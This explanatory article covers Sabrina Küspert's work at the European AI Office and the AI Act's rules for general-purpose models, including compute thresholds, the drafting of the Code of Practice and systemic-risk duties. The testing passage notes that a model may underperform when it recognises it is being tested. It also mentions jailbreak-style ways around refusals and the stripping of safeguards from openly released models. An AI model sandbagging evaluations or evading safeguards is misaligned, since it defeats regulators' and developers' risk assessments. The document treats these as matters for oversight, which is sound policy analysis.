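# Sabrina Küspert's work at the European AI Office on general-purpose AI rules

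## Küspert's post and the rules she works on

Sabrina Küspert is a policy officer at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises and enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. These rules form one chapter of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. They bind companies that develop models like those behind ChatGPT, wherever the companies are based, as soon as they put a model on the EU market. Küspert works on the governance of these models and the implementation of the Act, according to an undated Bennett School profile, *Sabrina Küspert*, on a University of Cambridge site.

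Before joining the AI Office, Küspert helped set up Boston Consulting Group's practice on responsible AI. She also researched trustworthy AI at the University of Oxford while she was a fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy now called interface. Her writing from that time already covered general-purpose AI models. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, February 2023) compared how companies release these models, and *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, July 2023) mapped their risks, grouping them into unreliability, misuse and systemic risk.

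From September 2023 to August 2024, she held a Mercator Fellowship on International Affairs, with a project on the global governance of trustworthy AI, according to *Sabrina Küspert*, a page published by Stiftung Mercator, which funded the fellowship. The Bennett School also lists a period, without dates, when she was on loan to the Commission as a seconded policy expert and negotiated the AI Act on its side. This secondment probably overlapped with the fellowship, because she was still publishing with the think tank in July 2023 and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on the Act that December.

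Neither profile gives the date she joined the AI Office. She was there by 7 May 2025, when she spoke for it in a session on AI's economic and societal implications at a workshop that Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy ran with the OECD. *The AI value chain* (2025), published by the institute, includes the programme. That is the latest firm date for her in the post. The undated profile still lists her in it, but public sources do not make clear whether she holds it at the end of 2026.

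### What a policy officer does, and who decides

"Policy officer" is the Commission's usual title for an official who handles a subject without managing a unit. Much of the work is drafting texts, negotiating them and coordinating with national authorities. Küspert's colleague Laura Jugel, for example, is a legal and policy officer in the AI Office's regulation team who works on the classification of AI systems as high-risk and on how member states implement the Act, according to EIPA's *Laura Jugel*, a page from a training institute for public officials. Tatjana Evas, an officer in the same Commission department, was on the team that drafted and negotiated the Act, where she mainly oversaw technical requirements, standards and market surveillance, according to Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas*. Küspert works on general-purpose models, but her public profiles do not give her specific tasks or her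 unit.

Decisions are made above Küspert's level. In September 2025 Kilian Gross was both deputy director of the Office and head of its regulation and compliance unit, according to *Workshop European Commission* (2025), a conference page from the German digital industry association Bitkom. Lucilla Sioli was the director. The Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answers for the Office in the European Parliament. The Commission itself formally takes the most important measures. It adopts guidelines, designates models as posing systemic risk and can change the thresholds in the law.

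Küspert's contribution is hard to separate from the Office's. Her name appears on her earlier think-tank writing and on the programmes of events where she has spoken as an official. The Office publishes its documents under the institution's name, and none of them publicly credits her. The record shows that she took part in negotiating the Act, but not which provisions she handled.

The Office does more than enforce the rules. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, said in an interview at a Washington think tank, transcribed in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), that at least three or four of its six units work on innovation policy and research funding. She called innovation and trust "two sides of the same coin". The unit names on the European Commission's web page *European AI Office* fit her description. Two units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and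 Compliance", deal with the Act, while the other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health and life science. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. It has more than 140 people in total, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Office is the regulator for general-purpose models, while national authorities do much of the supervision of other AI products. It develops methods for evaluating models, prepares guidance, and investigates possible breaches. It can demand documents from a model's provider, meaning the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide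 annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* An AI Board of member-state representatives and a scientific panel of independent experts advise the Office.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, so a chatbot is a system and the trained network inside it is a model. The rules for systems depend on what people use them for, while the rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of use.

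The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. This definition leaves a lot open. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, adds that models with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a European Commission Q&A from before the summer of 2025, added that a model limited to a single medium, such as text or images, can still qualify if the medium is flexible enough. On several other points the Commission promised only that clarifications would follow. The Code of Practice, the voluntary document in which independent experts set out a way to comply, could not provide them because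 the Commission had excluded definitions and thresholds from what the Code could cover.

The European Commission published these clarifications on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law. They are not binding, but providers have good reason to follow them because the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes.

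According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidelines count a smaller model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A very large model that only forecasts the weather does not qualify, nor does a language model trained with much less computation. The computation threshold is only indicative, so it does not settle every case near it.

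### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the same basic duties, which are mostly about information:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, for the AI Office and national authorities to request.
- It must give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
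- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

The second of these exists because firms build products on other companies' models. A firm that builds a recruitment tool this way has its own duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them without knowing what the model can do and how its developer tested it.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledged that open release may bring large benefits, including for safety research, but that it also makes safeguards easier to remove, and that a provider can do little about a model once the files are public. Providers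 of open models with systemic risk may therefore have to address the risks before release.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control over autonomous models. In addition to the basic duties, providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. These additional duties are much more demanding than the basic ones, which require a company to describe its model, because the company must also judge whether the model is dangerous and act on that judgment. They apply to only a handful of firms.

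### The compute threshold

A model can enter the second tier in two ways. The Commission can designate it, based on criteria such as its evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A model can also enter if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, because the Act then presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The provider can try to rebut this presumption but bears the burden of doing so.

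A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

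For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24, a little over half of the threshold. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The table also includes a one-billion-parameter model for comparison, and all three are assumed to generate text.

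| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Below the guidelines' 10^23 criterion |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | General-purpose model, basic duties |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, both sets of duties |

The guidelines are slightly more lenient than the recital suggests, as the first row shows. A model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so quite a few models of that size stay outside the rules.

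Compute is a convenient measure because a company knows it in advance. Training runs of this size need chips reserved long beforehand, so the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. But compute is a rougher measure of danger. The European Commission accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through its reach or the software others build around it, and it has the power to designate models in such cases. More companies will also cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Based on a 2024 estimate, the Commission put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. It can move the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the law.

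Modified models were a harder problem, because thousands of businesses fine-tune models that somebody else developed, training them a little further on their own data, and in principle each business could become the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That means more than 2 × 10^24 operations for the 100-billion-parameter model above, and more than 1.2 × 10^25 for the larger one. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

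Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of these amounts, so the rule leaves out nearly all downstream businesses. Those it covers have a reduced burden under the first tier, since their documentation only has to cover the modification. However, a rule based on compute will miss cases where a modest amount of further training changes a model's behaviour considerably, for instance by removing its safeguards.

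### When the duties apply

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to formally investigate providers and sanction them, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported. A Commission official told the outlet that the Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with the companies.

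Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for businesses. A provider that released a model in July 2025 therefore has about two years longer to comply than one that released a similar model that August.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, on which the institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May. The package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models was not postponed and began on the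 original date. The 2027 deadline for older models also appears to stand, though the Commission's explanation of it on the Service Desk predates the amendment.

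## How the Code of Practice was drafted

The AI Act states the duties of providers of general-purpose models in very broad terms. The provider of a model with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article that imposes these duties does not list the risks or explain how much protection is adequate. The basic duties leave similar gaps. For instance, every provider needs a policy for complying with copyright law, but there are several technical ways to put one into practice. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, rights-holders wanted strict measures on the use of their works in training, while providers wanted more freedom.

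EU product law usually fills gaps like these with harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards take years to produce. In August 2025, when the duties began, Marcelin and Apraxine still expected the standards for general-purpose models to be "a few years" away.

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice, which can be ready sooner. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate them (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024), and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025. A code must cover at least the basic duties and the additional ones for models with systemic risk. For the additional duties, it must also set out what the Act calls the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing the risks (quoted in MediaLaws, *AI Code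 of Practice 2nd draft analysis*). The AI Office can invite providers to sign a code but cannot make them do so, and a provider that declines must show another way that it complies.

### Who did what

The AI Office organised the process, and thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The Office issued a call for participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, and it also aimed for a balance of gender and geography. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists them all:

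| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance measures against systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

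Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked on duties that apply to only a handful of companies. The drafters assumed throughout that the number of such companies would stay small, and warned that they might have to introduce a more detailed system of tiers if it grew.

The Office coordinated the drafting discussions and documented their results, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts credited the Office with "organisational support and legal advice". The legal advice may have mattered a good deal, because the experts had to stay within the Act, but outsiders can't easily tell which passages it affected. The Office was itself responsible for two related texts, the template for the public summary of training data and the guidelines on which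 models the rules cover.

Küspert is not one of the thirteen experts, and the Commission's accounts of the process do not show whether she helped organise the work or advise the drafters.

The participants included model providers, companies that build on their models, rights-holders, civil society groups and academics. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 people at the opening meeting and more than 1,400 participants over the whole process. They could speak in working group meetings, where the experts also polled them, and send written comments on each draft.

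Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs because the Code was mainly addressed to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. All participants received the minutes, but critics later objected to the providers' extra access. For the last round, the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

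The member states took part through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024, met the full Board on 10 December, and appeared before a working group of the European Parliament the next day. At the end of the process, the Board and the Commission had to judge whether the Code was adequate.

### From the kick-off to the final text

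The process began with an online meeting of all participants on 30 September 2024. The AI Office had already collected almost 430 submissions in a public consultation and expected to present the final Code in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

The first draft came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment on it. The experts acknowledged that it was "light in detail" and added lists of open questions where they wanted help. They received 354 written responses, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and issued the next version on 19 December, only three weeks after comments had closed. They admitted that they had worked quickly and that some passages might be unchanged because they had not got to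 them yet, so unchanged wording in this draft is weak evidence that they had rejected a comment.

The second draft introduced sample performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. It also included notes explaining the main changes, some of which were linked directly to comments. For example, the first draft would have required the safety report a company sends to the AI Office to match the one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and could backfire, and the experts gave the example of legal departments demanding strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The experts removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind a company's decisions.

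Comments on the second draft were due by 15 January 2025, and 336 arrived. The Office had announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it appeared on 11 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all providers and sixteen for those whose models carry systemic risk, and it no longer included performance indicators. The experts had also limited the commitment to publish safety documents to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate the risks, explaining that the Act required no more than that. Participants could comment until 30 March.

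The deadline of 2 May passed without a final text. An unnamed AI Office official explained the delay to Euronews, saying the Commission had "received a number of requests to leave the consultations open longer than originally planned" (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

This explanation is plausible, since participants had been working to very short deadlines, but it is probably incomplete. The process was already three weeks behind when the third draft appeared, and that draft had not settled the main disputes. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, none of the first three drafts satisfied the stakeholders. The politics had also changed. The Commission was now trying to simplify EU rules while the experts were adding detail to one of them, and several European industries wanted to pause the entire Act. The Commission refused to move the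 legal deadlines.

The final version came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, contain 40 measures. Providers had just over three weeks to study it before the duties took effect. By the Commission's count, the experts had considered more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The opening consultation and the first two drafts account for 1,117 of those submissions, which suggests that the third draft drew the most, at more than 480.

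### How the list of systemic risks changed

The list of risks that every signatory must assess shows how much the text changed between versions. A signatory is a provider that has formally committed to follow the Code or one of its chapters. Much of the safety work starts from this list, because signatories must analyse each risk on it, decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, reduce it.

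| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Position of discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the list, with exceptions |
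| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

Alongside the first list, the experts asked participants what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

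In December, the experts cut the list from six risks to five by folding automated AI research, where models speed up the development of further models, into the entry on human oversight. They also narrowed the other entries. The entry on cyber offence had covered any risk from capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, but now covered only capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The entry on manipulation no longer mentioned loss of trust in the media. Discrimination, which the first draft had already limited to illegal cases, now had to come from the model's own tendencies rather than deliberate misuse.

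The experts also explained their criteria for selecting risks, which included whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. Abuse material, non-consensual images, privacy and surveillance went onto a secondary list that signatories had to consider when they looked for additional risks.

In March 2025 the experts made their largest cut, moving discrimination from the main list to other types of risk "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, the environment and democratic processes. They wrote that they wanted to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. They stressed that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but said other laws dealt with them better, including the EU's data protection regulation and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems.

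The legal definition of systemic risk partly supports both sides of this decision. It requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this requirement poorly, since a small, fairly old model can sort job applicants unfairly on a large scale, whereas only a very capable model is much help to someone building a biological weapon. But the definition also names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and a list of risks that leaves out discrimination barely covers them. The experts gave more weight to the capability requirement, which seems the more natural reading because capability distinguishes these models from others.

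It is unclear how much comments influenced the cut. The experts cited the law to justify it and did not mention who had argued for it. They explicitly attributed only one change in the main list to feedback. In December they had renamed "loss of control" as "loss of human oversight", and in March they restored the old name because stakeholders found it clearer.

The final version kept the four risks but partly restored the coverage of fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), signatories must also look for further risks, and in doing so "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. In March, these other risks had been only for "potential consideration". The entry on manipulation again refers to democratic processes, a reference the third draft had removed.

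Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its negotiations on the Act, said the final draft secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He added that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The treatment of discrimination supports both remarks. Companies have to consider it, but the final chapter also says that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination would therefore face the same test that led to its removal from the main list in March, and many companies will probably conclude that it does not qualify.

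### The adequacy decision

The Commission and the AI Board had to assess whether the finished Code covered the Act's duties. Both published their assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties took effect. The Commission confirmed that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, which set out the basic and additional duties, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The Commission also found that the Code contributed to the proper application of the Act and noted that it could be evaluated and adapted later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

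A negative verdict was unlikely by then. The Commission was assessing the result of a process its own AI Office had run, and the Board's members had met the chairs repeatedly while the text was still changing. A rejection would also have left providers without an approved code on the day their duties began.

The decision made signing more attractive. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, an approach the European Commission presents as more predictable and less work for companies. The Office also promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

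All three drafts of the Code stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the legal benefit more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies.

The Act originally also allowed the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity across the EU. A committee of member-state experts could have blocked this by a qualified majority. The AI Omnibus rewrote the paragraph on adequacy in 2026, and the amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new wording, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission assesses adequacy itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The paragraph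 no longer mentions approval by implementing act.

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by the summer of 2027. The experts who wrote the safety chapter had asked for reviews about that often. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases.

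## What providers of systemic-risk models must do, and how Küspert has explained it

The duties on models with systemic risk begin with the notification to the Commission, often months before there is a finished model to test. Article 55 of the AI Act then adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
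- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities.
- It must adequately protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against theft and tampering.

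Before August 2025, developers had made only voluntary promises of this kind, for example at an AI summit in Seoul. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis from Küspert's former think tank, interface, calls the Act's rules the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments. A model's status under the rules can change, and the European Commission expects the group of systemic-risk models to shift as the technology advances and society adapts to more capable models.

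Article 55 does not prescribe a method, but the Code's Safety and Security chapter offers a procedure. The European Commission maintains that the Code helps providers meet their existing duties and adds no new ones. Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, points out that a company can leave out part of the Code but must then prove compliance in that area another way.

### One model, from notification to release

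Suppose a company is about to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example, which is well above the threshold. It has signed the Safety and Security chapter and has never built a model this large. The company and its test results are invented, but the steps and deadlines come from the chapter.

The company reserves its chips in January and notifies the Commission. It must finalize a written framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The framework explains how the company will assess risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable, and who is responsible for what. It also states when the company will run quick tests during training, for instance each time the compute used so far doubles. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

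Large developers already had documents like this, but a newcomer has to write one from scratch. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, equates the framework with companies' existing safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The framework must also include the company's forecast of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached. Companies and regulators are still working out how to make such forecasts well. Risk forecasting was a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Commission meets companies that have signed the Code, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

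**Identifying the risks.** The company must assess the four risks on the Code's main list:

- The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- It could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- It could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.
- Humans could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.

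The company must also look for other systemic risks, with more discretion in how it does so. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of them, a person with basic training in biology uses the model to solve the practical problems of growing a pathogen.

To build these scenarios, the company considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it will have. The FAR.AI speaker said the chapter's lists of dangerous capabilities, tendencies and forms of access were the best available. The lists are useful because the same model can pose different risks in different settings. For example, a model that can write malicious code is more dangerous if it can also run that code on the internet without supervision.

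**Analysing them.** The company starts with information that does not depend on its own model, such as research literature, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. It then tests the model. For the biology scenario, it recruits two groups of students and asks them to plan harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills. One group has internet access and completes 30% of the steps correctly. The other also has the model, with its safeguards switched off, and completes 42%, so the model adds 12 percentage points.

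A test like this can easily understate the danger. The testers may be worse at getting results out of the model than a determined attacker, or the model may perform below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. The chapter requires signatories to guard against both problems. They must also normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and find nobody suitable. Signatories combine the results with their scenarios to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

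**Comparing the result with the criteria.** The framework divides each of the four main risks into tiers, which the company must define by measurable capabilities. Our company's second biological tier starts at a gain of 15 points. The measured gain was 12, but the trial was small and the true gain could be up to five points higher. The chapter requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, so the company treats the model as having reached the second tier.

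The company chose the 15-point limit itself. The chapter does not define how much help with biology is acceptable, so another signatory could set its limit at 25 and release the same model without further safeguards. The AI Office can question such a choice, and a company that sets its criteria in advance cannot quietly relax them after a disappointing test. Still, the chapter specifies the order of the steps much more firmly than the level of safety a model must reach.

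**Reducing the risk.** Reaching the second tier means the company must apply the safeguards it promised in its framework. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that checks the model's answers, and at first gives only vetted customers access to the full biology capabilities. These measures have to withstand deliberate attack, so the company repeats the trial with participants who know common ways around refusals. The gain falls to three points, or at most eight after allowing for error, and the company judges the risk acceptable. If the risk had stayed too high, the company would have had to add safeguards and start the assessment again, or restrict or cancel the release.

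Safeguards like these do little if someone steals the model's parameters and runs the model without them. The company must therefore specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including criminal groups and its own employees, and choose security measures to match. The chapter waives this commitment for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

The company gives the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes independent evaluators' reports. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version.

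A company can put the model on sale without the Office first approving the report, whereas a medicine must be licensed before sale. A mistake in the company's reasoning may therefore be discovered only after people have started using the model.

### After release

The company has to keep checking whether its assessment still holds. It collects reports from users and follows published research. It must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. If new evidence seriously undermines the case for release, the company has to update its report. Even without such evidence, it generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

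Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which run from the time the company learns that the model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

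The first report can be brief. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Incidents are harder to track when a customer has built the model into its own software. The model's developer may never see the harmful exchange, and the customer may not realise that the model caused the harm. The reporting duty therefore depends heavily on information from the companies that use the model.

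### Küspert's public talks

There is very little on record of how Küspert herself has explained these duties. Apart from the Cambridge workshop in May 2025, the record includes a panel on 23 May 2025 at CPDP, an annual conference on privacy and data protection in Brussels. CPDP's *Over-enforcement or Under-protection* lists her as a speaker alongside a company lawyer, a privacy scholar and a legal officer from BEUC, the European consumer organisation. ALTEP DP, a research project at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, hosted the panel.

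The organisers wanted to discuss whether the AI Office could enforce the rules without being too strict or too lenient. Their questions included whether simpler compliance for general-purpose models would weaken the protection of fundamental rights, and how the Commission's aim of promoting innovation would affect enforcement. These were awkward questions for an official three weeks after the Code had missed its legal deadline. Küspert's answers are not known, because CPDP's *Session Reports* (2025) for that day do not cover the panel, and the programme alone does not prove that she attended.

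According to her speaker biography in the programme, Küspert focuses on "setting up the governance system for general-purpose AI", a more specific description than those in her other profiles.

Other officials presented the Act in the Office's early public webinars for organisations preparing to comply. Kilian Gross, Irina Orssich and Laura Jugel spoke at the first, on 28 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Webinar exploring the Architecture of the AI Act* (2024). The second, on 17 December, had general-purpose models on its agenda. The European Commission's *Second Webinar on the architecture of the AI Act* (2024) lists the speakers as Yordanka Ivanova, Friederike Grosse-Holz and Antoine-Alexandre André.

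### What she argued before the Act existed

Küspert's own views are easier to find in the article she wrote with Nicolas Moës and Connor Dunlop on the value chain of general-purpose AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, published it on 10 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. The draft law treated AI much like any other product, with one maker and an intended purpose. Küspert and her colleagues pointed out that a general-purpose model has no single purpose and that several companies may share control of it.

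How they share it depends largely on how the developer releases the model. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). It can then charge for each use, improve the model and cut off customers who misuse it, but customers may have little ability to examine or retrain the model.

The other route is open release, where anyone can download, inspect and change the model. Users need their own computing power, and the developer loses control over what they do with the model. The developer can still make money indirectly, for example by selling hosting or support, and may gain a reputation that attracts staff and partners. The article illustrated the two routes with similar image generators. OpenAI offered DALL-E through an API, while Stability AI and RunwayML released Stable Diffusion openly.

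The three authors recommended neither API access nor open release. They thought an API could provide better safeguards but would concentrate control in the most powerful companies. Open release would spread access more fairly, but it had already led to racist and sexist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. They noted that the two overlap, since developers often imitate a model offered through an API and release the imitation openly. They also listed seven other ways of doing business with these models, from marketplaces to versions built for a single client. A law written around today's release methods could therefore quickly become outdated.

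They ended with five questions for legislators:

1. How should the law define general-purpose AI?
2. How should it take account of the different motives behind open release, given that some developers are volunteers and others are companies with a commercial strategy?
3. Which regulatory tools will still work when business models change?
4. How can regulators gain the capacity to oversee these models?
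5. How can the people affected by the models have a say in how they are governed?

### How the final rules compare

On the third question, the authors wanted the same requirements for design, quality and reliability however a company releases its model, so that the law would not distort the market. They accepted that compliance and enforcement methods would have to vary.

The Act largely follows this principle. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The duties for systemic-risk models are also the same for both routes. But for other models, the Act exempts free and open-source releases from the two documentation duties.

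The exemption saves an open developer a fair amount of work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider that follows the Code fills in a standard form covering the model's technical specifications, datasets, computing and energy use, among other things, and keeps it for at least ten years. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that the developer has already published the model. This is a good argument where customers are concerned, because they can examine the model directly, but it is weaker for regulators, because the parameters do not show how the developer selected its data or tested the model. The exemption therefore goes somewhat further than the flexibility in compliance methods that the 2023 article proposed.

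Under the Commission guidelines, a developer cannot claim the exemption if it charges for access to the model or if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use. A company that gives a model away to build its reputation or attract staff can still qualify, even though its motives are commercial.

The same duties can allow a systemic-risk model to be released through an API but rule out an open release. If our imagined company published its model's parameters, anyone could remove the output filter and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company could not restrict access to vetted customers or recall the copies. It would have to show that the biological risk was acceptable without most of the safeguards it had relied on, and given its own test results, it would probably fail.

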